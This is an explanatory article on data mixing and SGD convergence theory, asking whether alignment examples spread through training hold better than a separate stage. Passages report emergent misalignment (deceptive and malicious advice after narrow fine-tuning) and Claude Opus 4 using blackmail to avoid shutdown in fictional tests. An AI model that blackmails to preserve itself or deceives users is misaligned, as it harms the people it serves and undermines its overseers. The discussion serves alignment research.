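# Data mixing and the i.i.d. assumption in the training of language models

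## Training batches, training stages and the question of mixing

Data mixing is the practice of combining several kinds of text, in chosen proportions, to train a language model. Developers mostly use it to balance knowledge and skills, for example by setting the shares of code, mathematics and web pages. It also bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers train language models in stages, and they usually put the examples meant to teach intended behaviour, such as honesty or refusing harmful requests, in a separate block before continuing with other material. This raises the question of whether the behaviour would hold better if those examples were spread throughout training. Part of the answer is mathematical, because much of the theory of training assumes that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution (independent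 and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), and a pipeline that changes its data from stage to stage breaks that assumption.

### One step of training

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. The loss, ℓ(θ; x), measures how badly the model predicts a given text x. It is usually the average, over all tokens in x, of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, the loss is 1.61 when q is 0.2, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 0 when q is 1.

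The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ; x), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small move of all parameters against the gradient lowers the loss on x. Computing the gradient over an entire dataset before every move would cost far too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) works from a small sample instead, the batch. Each step takes B examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters:

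θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θₖ; xᵢ)

Here k is the step number, i indexes the B examples in the batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients but still averages over the batch.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with all their training data. In pretraining, the version with 7 billion parameters trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, or roughly 500 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. It trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in about 1.4 million steps.

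### The stages and their data

Pretraining comes first and, for Olmo 3, uses more than 90% of the compute. The model learns to continue ordinary documents. By token count, these are 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, and most of the rest is mathematics.

Midtraining applies the same loss to a smaller and more selective collection. Olmo 3's has 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. About a fifth is synthetic mathematics and another fifth code. Question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning and instructions make up more than a quarter, and the remaining third is high-quality web pages and PDFs. (Olmo 3 then has a short extra stage that teaches the model to handle long inputs.)

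In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with a target answer, and the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which reasons at length before it answers, was trained for two passes over 2.27 million such examples. Many pipelines add preference tuning, where each prompt has a better and a worse answer and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Olmo 3 used 200,000 of these pairs, with the better answers taken from a strong model and the worse ones, deliberately, from a much weaker one.

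In reinforcement learning (RL), the model receives prompts without answers to imitate. It writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a grader gives each answer a reward r. The grader may compare a mathematical result with the known solution, run code against tests, or be another language model that scores the text. In Olmo 3's version, each answer receives an advantage, A = r − (mean reward of the group). Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. Olmo 3's RL stage used about 105,000 prompts on mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and general chat.

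Commercial pipelines are more complicated. In *Q&A 3*, a question session for an online course on post-training (the training that follows the base model), Lambert describes "a shocking number of stages", with branches that developers train separately and later merge. He also finds midtraining and SFT almost indistinguishable in some ways, since both now introduce the reasoning behaviour that RL develops.

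### Shuffled batches in a sequential pipeline

Developers usually shuffle the data within a stage. A random pretraining batch of 500 Olmo 3 sequences would contain about 380 from web pages, 70 from PDFs and 35 from code, and a batch from the last day of the stage would look much like one from the first. This is close to i.i.d. sampling, but not exact, because a trainer who works through a shuffled list doesn't draw the same item again until the list runs out. The similarity to i.i.d. sampling ends at the boundary between stages, where the distribution changes within a single step, first from web pages and code to prompts with answers, and later to prompts with rewards.

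Reinforcement learning departs from the i.i.d. assumption even within a single training stage. The model generates its own training text, so the distribution of that text changes as the parameters change. Olmo 3's procedure also drops any group of answers that all earned the same reward, because such a group gives no gradient. Which prompts contribute to training therefore depends on what the model can already do.

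Training stages can share data. Ettinger and colleagues kept web pages and PDFs in midtraining to avoid too large a shift in the data, and two thirds of the tokens in their long-input stage came from the midtraining mix. But developers generally choose the proportions of the data mix one stage at a time. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the mixing strategies of the different stages as "largely fragmented and mutually independent".

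In the SFT set for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Think model, about 4% of the examples have prompts from safety datasets. In preference tuning, about 6% of the prompts do. The list of RL prompts has no safety category, so the model's last updates are aimed at other things, yet its average score on safety benchmarks rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during RL. The general chat prompts may have included some safety material, since some of them came from an older collection that also supplied safety prompts for SFT. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever a later stage leaves out will decay.

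### What counts as an alignment example

An alignment example is a training example that shows, describes or rewards the behaviour developers intend. All other training data is task data, which teaches knowledge and skills. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes training Claude models on three forms of alignment example: documents, chat demonstrations and RL environments.

A document describes the behaviour from outside, in the format of pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) had language models write about a billion tokens of such text for roughly $500. Each document shows an AI in a scenario and the action it takes. In one test scenario, an AI can help researchers by sharing what it knows about its own workings, although this might lead to new restrictions on it. A matching document could be a news article about an AI that shares the information.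 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used documents from the same dataset, including papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. These documents also explain why the AI avoided the alternative. Documents can instead discuss the rules themselves. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning on texts about the model's specification, the written statement of how it should behave.

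A demonstration is a prompt with a good answer, as in SFT. In Anthropic's "difficult advice" dataset, the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model learns to imitate answers that give thoughtful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

A reinforcement learning (RL) task consists of a prompt and a way to grade the model's response. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who is drafting a blog post about curcumin, a compound in turmeric, for Crohn's disease. The user cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and wants a plain answer about whether it exists. The grading rubric rewards an answer that retracts the claim, invents no new citations, separates the evidence on Crohn's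 disease from that on ulcerative colitis, and makes only claims that someone can check. Tasks like this made up 5% of the training data in the experiment, and ordinary RL data made up the other 95%.

Alignment examples and task data overlap. A model can learn some medicine as well as honesty from the curcumin conversation, and it can learn behaviour from task data that nobody intended to teach.

### Forgetting and emergent misalignment

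Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of previously learned behaviour when a network trains on different data. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, under the name catastrophic interference. They taught a small neural network sums involving the number one, then trained it on sums involving two, and the network quickly lost the earlier ones. The network used the same parameters for both sets of sums, and nothing in the gradient for the new set protected the old one.

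In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out that moving from one training phase to the next is a case of continual learning, in which a model must learn from new data without losing what it learned before. When they trained small language models, of up to 530 million parameters, on five text collections in turn and never returned to earlier data, the models forgot severely.

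Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of damage in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the misalignment varies from one test question to another.

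Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, suggest viewing emergent misalignment as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which the model "forgets" its earlier alignment. The comparison is useful because it brings in remedies from continual learning, but the new data can differ in kind. When a network forgets sums with one after training on sums with two, the new sums do not contradict the old ones. Insecure code, however, is an example of bad conduct, and training on it may strengthen a harmful tendency as well as weaken a good one. Reminding a model of its earlier behaviour might therefore be enough to prevent ordinary forgetting but not to counteract data that train the opposite behaviour.

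### Two intuitions about mixing

Suppose that alignment examples make up a share p of every batch, counted in examples. (If the trainer averages the loss over tokens, long examples weigh more and p should count tokens.) The average gradient then splits in two:

g = p · g_align + (1 − p) · g_task

Mixing should keep the intended behaviour from drifting because every batch includes alignment examples. If learning from task data damages the behaviour, the loss on those examples goes up, and g_align pushes the parameters back. In sequential training, p is zero for whole stages at a time, so nothing in the update corrects the damage during those stages. Even with mixing, the correction may be incomplete, because with a small p and task data that conflict with the behaviour, the two terms in the update may cancel at a point some way from where the developers want the model to be.

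The worry about mixing also concerns g_align, which the trainer computes only on the alignment examples in the training set. A model can keep its loss low on those examples while its behaviour changes everywhere else, if it has learned the intended behaviour only for those examples.

Azarbal and colleagues showed both forgetting and this narrow kind of learning in a toy experiment. They taught a small language model to name a colour for a point based on its position and an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals and positive emotions, and the model reached 100% accuracy. Then they trained it further on positive-emotion words alone, with the colours swapped, and accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. Next they mixed in examples with a single word from another category. In most cases the model got that word right but still failed on the other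 words in its category. The exception was the category of meaningless character strings, where training on one string restored much of the accuracy on the rest. With five words from a category, accuracy recovered further, and for most categories it also rose on other categories that were not in the added data.

Something similar happened at full scale when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of the alignment training was chat without tool use, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting. In fictional tests where the model acted as an agent and faced being shut down, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic mainly attributes this to tendencies left over from pretraining that the later, mostly chat-based training failed to discourage.

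A toy task with colours cannot settle how a large model will treat honesty, but it does suggest that the two intuitions differ less over rehearsal than over how much of a model's behaviour a given set of alignment examples preserves. The share p indicates little about this, because five hundred near-copies of one refusal can fill the same fraction of a batch as five hundred varied dilemmas. Testing is also complicated by conditional misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad part of the training data. A model trained on a mixture could then pass every ordinary test and still have the fault.

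## What the i.i.d. assumption does in the theory of SGD

The phrase "independent and identically distributed" refers to two assumptions in machine learning, and mixing helps with only one of them. The optimisation assumption is that the trainer draws every example in every batch independently from one training distribution, D. The generalisation assumption is that the inputs the finished model receives come from the same D as its training examples.

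*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) distinguishes two quantities that a trainer might want to lower. The empirical risk is the model's average loss on its n training examples. The expected risk is its average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, and is the quantity that matters in deployment. If the n examples are independent draws from that distribution, the gap between the two risks shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). This result does not apply to deployment inputs that come from a different distribution.

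Shuffling alignment examples into every batch satisfies the i.i.d. assumption used in optimisation theory, but it does not make users' requests resemble the training distribution D. Claude 4's alignment examples were mostly chat-based, so even if Anthropic had spread them evenly through training, the data would still have contained hardly any cases of an agent facing shutdown.

Coverage matters because it bounds the loss in deployment. If no kind of input is more than C times as common in deployment as in D, the average loss in deployment is at most C times the average loss on D, since the loss is never negative. If a situation makes up 0.01% of the training mixture and 1% of deployment, C is at least 100. If a situation that occurs in deployment is missing from the mixture, there is no bound. Adding examples of that situation lowers C, wherever they appear in the training order.

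### From random batches to a convergence bound

In mixed training with a fixed share p, counted in examples, each draw is an alignment example with probability p and task data otherwise. The average loss over such draws is

L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_task(θ) + p · L_align(θ)

where L_task and L_align are the average losses on the two kinds of data. Write gₖ for the average gradient of the B examples in batch k. The proof that SGD makes progress on L has four steps, and Bottou and colleagues give it in a more general form. It doesn't require L to be convex, that is, bowl-shaped with no false bottoms.

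**The mean of the batch gradient.** Given the current parameters, the average of gₖ over all the batches that the trainer might draw next is the true gradient:

E[gₖ | θₖ] = ∇L(θₖ)

An estimate with this property is called unbiased. The property relies on the examples being identically distributed, because every example must come from the distribution D that defines L. It also relies on independence between steps. The parameters θₖ depend on all the earlier batches, so if the next batch were correlated with those, knowing θₖ would change the probabilities of what the next batch contains.

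**The variance.** Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of a single example's gradient. Then

E[‖gₖ − ∇L(θₖ)‖² | θₖ] ≤ σ²/B

This line uses independence within the batch. The squared error of an average contains one term for each example and one for each pair of examples, and for independent examples the pair terms average to zero. Sixteen copies of one example would have the variance of a single example. (A fixed-quota batch, with a set number of examples from each source, keeps the same mean and has no more variance than this, although its examples are not strictly i.i.d.)

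**One step down.** Assume that L is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move. A step of SGD then satisfies

L(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L(θₖ) − η ∇L(θₖ)·gₖ + (βη²/2)‖gₖ‖²

The middle term is the progress that the slope predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. Averaging over batches, with a learning rate η of at most 1/β, gives

E[L(θₖ₊₁) | θₖ] ≤ L(θₖ) − (η/2)‖∇L(θₖ)‖² + βη²σ²/(2B)

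**The sum over T steps.** The loss at the end of one step is the loss at the start of the next, so the intermediate values cancel when the inequalities are added up. This cancellation also depends on "identically distributed", because L has to be the same function at every step. Let Δ be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Dividing by ηT/2 leaves

average of E‖∇L(θₖ)‖² over T steps ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηβσ²/B

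The term 2Δ/(ηT) shrinks as training goes on. Only a lower learning rate or a larger batch reduces the noise term ηβσ²/B. If the η that balances the two terms is below 1/β, using it makes the bound 2√(2Δβσ²/(BT)). Since BT is the total number of examples, using four times as many halves the bound, whether they are split into many small batches or fewer large ones.

SGD descends from *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which dealt with the noise by shrinking the steps. The paper requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the method can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. A step size proportional to 1/k at step k meets both conditions.

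### A different share is a different objective

The proof holds for any value of p, the share of alignment data, and p need not match any proportion in the real world. Consider a model with a single parameter θ, a task loss of ½(θ − 1)² and an alignment loss of ½θ². The mixture has its minimum at θ = 1 − p. With p = 5%, i.i.d. training moves θ toward 0.95, where the alignment loss is 0.45. With p = 50%, it moves θ toward 0.5, where the alignment loss is 0.125. Both runs satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, so a developer who dislikes the outcome at 5% would have to change the objective, because better shuffling would not help. If one value of θ minimised both losses, p would not move the minimum and would affect only how fast training reached it.

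A share that changes between stages, as in sequential training, breaks the assumption. The batches can still be i.i.d. within each stage, and the bound then holds for each stage separately, with a different L. In the bound for the task stage, the earlier alignment training affects only Δ, the starting gap. The one-parameter model ends its task stage near θ = 1, with an alignment loss of about 0.5, wherever it started. A real network has many minima, so the order of the stages can also affect where it ends up.

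### What the bound leaves open

A small gradient does not imply a low loss. Bottou and colleagues point out that, without convexity, the theory doesn't limit how far the loss is from the best achievable, and training can slow down on a plateau. Even if training reaches a minimum, the bound doesn't determine which of the many minima it is. Two sets of parameters can have the same loss on every example in the mixture and behave differently on other inputs. In the colour-naming experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, a network that got the one added word right and failed on the rest of that word's category could have had a very low loss on the mixture.

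Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) explain in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* that SGD with a constant learning rate generally converges to a probability distribution over parameters rather than to a single set of parameters. In their most extreme example, there are two possible updates, one that always sends the parameters to a point x₀ and one that always sends them to y₀. The result then depends only on the last update, however long training lasts.

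The i.i.d. assumption is also sufficient for progress but not necessary, and some other order of the examples might do better. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports 99.5% test accuracy on a toy problem in modular arithmetic with two fixed orders, and 0.30% with random ones.

### Shuffling instead of independent draws

Trainers usually shuffle a list of n items instead of drawing from it independently, and if they make several passes, or epochs, they tend to reshuffle before each one. Theorists call this random reshuffling. It violates the first line of the proof because, partway through an epoch, the parameters depend on which items have already been used. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020) stress in *Random Reshuffling* that the steps are then biased, so a single step need not approximate a step along the full gradient.

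The bias is mostly helpful. *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2015) gives an example with two losses, ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)² + ½x², whose sum is lowest at x = 0. At that point their gradients are −1 and +1. Suppose training starts there with a learning rate of 0.1 and takes two steps. Reshuffling uses each loss once, so the two steps nearly cancel and x ends at −0.02 or 0.01, depending on the order. Independent draws pick the same loss twice half the time, which leaves x at 0.19 or −0.18.

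For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that reshuffling can reduce the excess loss almost as fast as 1/k², where k is the number of epochs. SGD with independent draws can reduce it no faster than 1/k.

Neural networks are not convex, and there the result of Mishchenko and colleagues is more relevant. If T again counts steps and n is the number of steps in an epoch, their bound on the smallest expected squared gradient at the start of any epoch is

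12Δ/(ηT) + 2η²β²nσ²

The noise term now contains η² instead of η, so lowering the learning rate reduces it faster. But the proof only covers learning rates up to 1/(2βn), which with 10,000 batches in an epoch is 1/20,000 of the limit in the i.i.d. bound. Reshuffling needs fewer gradient computations than independent draws only when the trainer wants a gradient norm below about σ/√n, which is a demanding target for a large dataset.

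*Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) removed the restriction on the learning rate for convex losses. For any learning rate below 2/β and any number of epochs, the guarantee for reshuffling is at least as good as the one for independent draws, up to constant factors. When each method uses its best learning rate, the guarantee for reshuffling becomes strictly better only after a number of epochs proportional to n. *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021) makes much the same point about losses that are far steeper in some directions than in others. The convex theory therefore suggests that shuffling is about as good as i.i.d. sampling for the one or two passes common in language model training.

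In the analysis by Mishchenko and colleagues, going through unshuffled data in a fixed, possibly unlucky order makes the noise term worse by a factor of n. They also compared the methods on logistic regression with three datasets. Shuffling once at the start worked about as well as reshuffling every epoch, and not shuffling did much worse. Reading a data file with all its alignment examples at the end, without shuffling it, is an example of using such a fixed order.

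Pretraining often makes only one pass over the data, which is simpler to analyze. If the dataset consists of n independent draws from some wider distribution, reading the shuffled list once amounts to drawing n fresh examples, so the i.i.d. bound applies to the expected risk. Bottou and colleagues note that their analysis no longer applies once the data run out.

Alignment examples run out much sooner than web pages. Tice and colleagues generated a billion tokens of alignment documents, which would make up 0.017% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. To raise that share to 1%, a developer would have to repeat the documents about 59 times. From the second pass on, the convergence guarantee applies only to the loss on those documents, not to the loss on new ones like them. Documents that a language model wrote from a limited set of prompts are also unlikely to be independent draws from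 a distribution much broader than those prompts cover.

### Dependent samples and the mixing time

Some data arrive as a stream in which neighbouring items resemble each other. The usual model is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Its mixing time, τ, is roughly the number of steps until the starting state hardly matters. Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, define it as the number of steps after which, from any starting state, every event has a probability within 0.25 of its long-run value.

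A data loader might deliver alignment batches and task batches in runs. Suppose that after a task batch, the next batch has a 0.05% chance of being an alignment batch, and that after an alignment batch, the next has a 0.95% chance of being a task batch. Over a long period, 5% of batches are alignment batches, but runs of task batches last 2,000 batches on average and runs of alignment batches about 105. The mixing time of this loader is 133 batches.

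*Stochastic Gradient Descent under Markov-Chain Sampling Schemes* (Even, 2023) warns that with such data the average next gradient, given the current parameters, can be arbitrarily far from ∇L. In the middle of a task run, for example, it is almost exactly ∇L_task. Proofs can handle this by analyzing a later sample instead of the next one. The central idea of *Ergodic Mirror Descent* (Duchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2011) is that a sample drawn long enough after the current parameters were computed is nearly independent of them, so its gradient at those parameters is nearly unbiased.

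SGD on dependent data usually needs more data by a factor of τ, the mixing time. For non-convex losses with a bounded range, Dorfman and Levy (2022), in *Adapting to Mixing Time in Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data*, showed that the gradient norm shrinks as (τ/T)^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Its square shrinks as √(τ/T), which is the i.i.d. rate with T/τ steps in place of T. In the example, 133 batches from the loader would be about as useful as one independent batch. *Finite-Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Markov Randomness* (2020) reports rates within a logarithmic factor of those for independent data, but that factor includes the mixing time, so a slowly mixing stream still needs more data.

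Another of Even's results is a lower bound for methods that draw their training examples from a Markov chain. The bound depends on the hitting time, which is the expected wait for the state that takes longest to reach. For the loader, this is the average wait of 2,000 batches between the start of a task run and the next alignment example, and no choice of learning rate shortens it.

For linear regression, Bresler and colleagues showed that if the noise in the answers may depend on the inputs, every method has a worst-case error about τ times larger than with independent data. They also showed that the crude method of keeping one sample from every stretch of roughly τ and discarding the rest achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary SGD with a constant learning rate can do worse, because on some chains it remains biased by an amount proportional to the learning rate,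 however much data it receives.

They found a better method for one special case, in which the inputs follow a Gaussian autoregressive chain, where each input is a slightly shrunken copy of the one before plus fresh noise. The method is a version of experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning in which the trainer stores recent samples and draws from the store at random. The trainer fills a buffer from the stream, discards the first part of the buffer so that neighbouring buffers are nearly independent, and takes random draws from the rest before moving on to the next buffer. This reduced the factor τ to √τ, so a mixing time of 10,000 would give a factor of 100.

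The proof requires buffers of more than 55,000 samples and a number of dimensions that grows with the fourth power of the buffer size. These conditions are far from any practical setting, but replay also beat both SGD and the discarding method in a simulation with 10 dimensions and buffers of 10,000 samples. The result is weak evidence about forgetting, because all the buffers come from one chain with one correct answer and the trainer never goes back to an old buffer. Replay here shuffles a stream, with no change of distribution to protect against.

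None of these results apply to sequential training. A pipeline that finishes its alignment stage and never returns to it has no long-run data mixture to approach, so its mixing time is undefined.

### Adam

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, fits the theory less well than plain SGD. Bottou and colleagues allow rescaling of the gradient, for example with a separate positive learning rate for each parameter, provided that the scaling is uncorrelated with the current gradient. Adam computes its scaling partly from the current gradient, and it moves along a running average that includes gradients computed at earlier parameter values.

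Without its memory of past gradients, Adam would move each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction opposite its gradient. Suppose a parameter has a gradient of −1 on task data and +30 on alignment examples, and that the share p of alignment examples is 5%. The average gradient is +0.55, so SGD lowers the parameter on average. Sign updates on single examples would raise it 95% of the time. Large batches mostly remove this discrepancy, because the average gradient over a batch usually has the right sign. Still, p describes the effective objective less exactly under Adam than under SGD.

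### Why reinforcement learning data is not identically distributed

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it trains on, so they aren't drawn i.i.d. from a fixed list, though the prompts may be.

The original theory never required identical distributions. Robbins and Monro imagined an experimenter who sets a level, such as a dose, observes a noisy response and then adjusts the level. In their worked example, each test yields only "response" or "no response", and the experimenter wants to find the level at which a given fraction of subjects respond. Each observation comes from a different distribution because the level keeps changing. Their proof requires the average response at each level to be a fixed function of that level. Bottou and colleagues likewise let the current parameters influence the choice of the next samples.

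Reinforcement learning can satisfy this weaker condition. Its objective is the expected reward J(θ), the average of the reward r(x, y) over the prompts and the model's own answers. The gradient of J is

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ ln π_θ(y | x)]

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x, and the average runs over answers from the current model. Fresh answers therefore give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of one fixed function, even though no two steps share a data distribution. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of G answers, as Olmo 3's procedure does, multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction alone. Dropping the groups in which every answer earned the same reward rescales it again, also without turning it.

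Training departs from the condition in other ways too. Trainers often make several updates with one set of answers, or generate the answers with a slightly older copy of the model. The average gradient then reflects what the older model would write, and the usual corrections leave some bias. A grader that changes during training alters J itself. The theorems about Markov chains don't apply here, because Even's analysis covers only chains whose transitions don't depend on the parameters. Other research covers chains whose transitions do.

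Even with fresh answers, a small gradient is less reassuring in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a model answers a prompt honestly with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single parameter, and receives a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for any other. The gradient of the expected reward is q(1 − q). At q = 0.001 this is about 0.001, so by the measure in the bound, training has nearly converged, even though the model is dishonest 99.9% of the time. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, 99.2% of the groups would contain no honest answer and give no gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, a demonstration of the honest answer has a loss of −ln q, whose gradient has size 1 − q, or 0.999. When the model almost never behaves as intended initially, the same share of alignment examples can therefore produce a gradient about a thousand times larger in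 supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning.

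## Sequential and mixed training compared

The convergence bound describes how fast SGD lowers the loss on a mixture. It has little bearing on a model that already behaves as intended and then trains on other data. Looking at a single SGD step is more useful in that case.

Suppose a model takes one SGD step on task data, from θ to θ − η g_task. Here g_task and g_align are the gradients of the task loss and the alignment loss at θ. To first order in the learning rate η, the alignment loss changes by

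L_align(θ − η g_task) − L_align(θ) ≈ −η g_task · g_align

A training step on task data lowers the alignment loss if the inner product of the task and alignment gradients, g_task · g_align, is positive. It leaves the loss unchanged if the inner product is zero and raises it if the inner product is negative, which means that the gradients conflict.

A completed alignment stage complicates this picture. It leaves g_align close to zero, so the inner product is close to zero for any task data. The change in the alignment loss then depends on the next term of the expansion:

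(η²/2) g_task · H_align g_task

H_align is the Hessian of the alignment loss, the matrix of second derivatives that determines how g_align changes as the parameters move. At a minimum of the alignment loss, g_align is zero and the term g_taskᵀ H_align g_task cannot be negative. After one step on task data, g_align is about −η H_align g_task, and its inner product with g_task is negative unless the alignment loss is flat in the direction of the step. The first step therefore does little damage, but it puts the two gradients in conflict, which makes the following steps harmful.

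Mixed training adds a correction. If alignment examples have a share p of each batch, counted in examples, the average step changes the alignment loss by about

−η [(1 − p) g_task · g_align + p ‖g_align‖²]

The second term in the brackets lowers the loss whenever g_align is nonzero. On average, then, alignment examples have no effect on a model that has already learned them perfectly, and they help only after training on task data has made the model worse at them.

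### How the order of two steps matters

Suppose SGD takes a step on batch A and then a step on batch B. The first step moves the parameters, so the gradient for B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − η H_B g_A. Ignoring terms of order η³, the two possible orders end at

A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

The end points differ by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, identifies the bracketed expression as the Lie bracket of the two gradients. This quantity from differential geometry is zero everywhere when following the two gradients in either order leads to the same place.

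The order of a single pair of small steps makes only a tiny difference, and swapping the steps flips its sign, so shuffling makes these differences largely cancel. In a sequential pipeline, every alignment step comes before every task step, so the differences can add up. Dherin expects the bracket to be small for two batches from the same data and large when the data change sharply, and conjectures that it is related to catastrophic forgetting. The paper derives the bracket but does not test the conjecture on a network.

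Combining both kinds of data in one step also has a drawback. Dherin calculates that SGD on the mixture behaves as if its loss contained an extra term, (η/2) · p(1 − p) · g_task · g_align. Lowering this term moves the model towards regions where the two gradients conflict, which can slow learning. Taking separate steps on the two kinds of data avoids the extra term but introduces the Lie bracket. Both effects shrink as the learning rate falls.

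### Conflict, slack and speed

The one-parameter model from the discussion of shares has L_task = ½(θ − 1)² and L_align = ½θ². Suppose an alignment stage has left θ at 0. The inner product of the two losses' gradients is θ(θ − 1), which is negative between 0 and 1. Because the gradients conflict over this range, a 5% share of alignment examples doesn't stop θ until it reaches 0.95.

With a learning rate of 0.1, one alignment step followed by one task step ends at 0.10, and the reverse order ends at 0.09. With ten steps of each, the end points are 0.65 and 0.23. With a hundred of each, they are almost exactly 1 and 0, so the end point depends almost entirely on the last stage.

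Now consider a model with two parameters, where

L_task = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² and L_align = ½θ₂²

and training again starts from zero, at (0, 0). Any point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 solves the task, and one of those points, (1, 0), has no alignment loss either. Task data alone does not find it. The task gradient is the same for both parameters, so they rise together and training stops at (0.5, 0.5), the nearest solution to the starting point. With any positive share of alignment examples, as long as some task data remains, the only minimum of the mixture is (1, 0).

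| Model | Training data | End point | Task loss | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | Task data only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One parameter | 5% alignment examples | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.451 |
| Two parameters | Task data only | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Two parameters | 5% alignment examples | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The table doesn't show how long this takes. The Hessian of the two-parameter mixture has a large eigenvalue near 2 and a small one of about p/2, which determine how fast the error shrinks in two different directions. With p = 5% and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters first move almost straight toward (0.5, 0.5). By step 21, θ₂ has reached 0.47, nearly as bad as without any alignment examples. The parameters then move slowly along the line of task solutions, and θ₂ falls to 0.25 after about 280 steps and to 0.04 after 1,000. With p = 20%, the error along the line halves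 every 74 steps instead of every 281.

The benefit of mixing therefore depends heavily on whether the task leaves any slack, that is, parameters that can change without hurting task performance. Where the two kinds of data truly conflict, mixing in a small share gives a small improvement, and longer training doesn't help. Where there is slack, even a small share eventually leads training to a solution that satisfies both, but the run may end before it gets there. Large networks have many spare parameters, which is a reason to hope that they resemble the two-parameter model. If they do, a test early in a mixed run could give poor results even though the mixture has a good solution.

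### Forgetting in sequential linear regression

A developer might instead respond to the damage at (0.5, 0.5) with another alignment stage. This moves the model to (0.5, 0), which repairs the behaviour but raises the task loss from 0 to 0.125. Another task stage moves the model to (0.75, 0.25), and another alignment stage moves it to (0.75, 0). Alternating the stages further continues this zigzag towards (1, 0).

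Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed this kind of zigzag in general in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*. They trained a linear model on a sequence of regression tasks, fitting each one perfectly before starting the next, and assumed that some set of parameters solves all the tasks. Each stage then moves the parameters to the nearest point that solves the current task. This never moves them further from the joint solution, but the loss on earlier tasks can still go up.

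For two tasks, forgetting depends on the angles between the sets of inputs that the tasks use. If every angle is 0° or 90°, the second task causes no forgetting, whatever the answers are. After a single pass, worst-case forgetting peaks at 45°, which is the angle in the two-parameter model. If the two tasks keep alternating, the most harmful angle shrinks, because each correction is tiny when the tasks are nearly identical. The worst case still improves, and after k stages the average squared error on the tasks is at most about 1/(2e(k − 1)), or 0.01 after ten rounds of both.

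With more tasks, each seen once, some orders can make the model forget almost everything, even though a joint solution exists. Evron and colleagues constructed such sequences. Neighbouring tasks in them are so similar that each stage brings the parameters barely closer to the joint solution, while the last task is nearly at right angles to most of the earlier ones. Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle or drawing them at random prevents this outcome in the long run. For random draws, they show that the expected forgetting after k draws is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of parameters and r is the average number of independent constraints that a task imposes.

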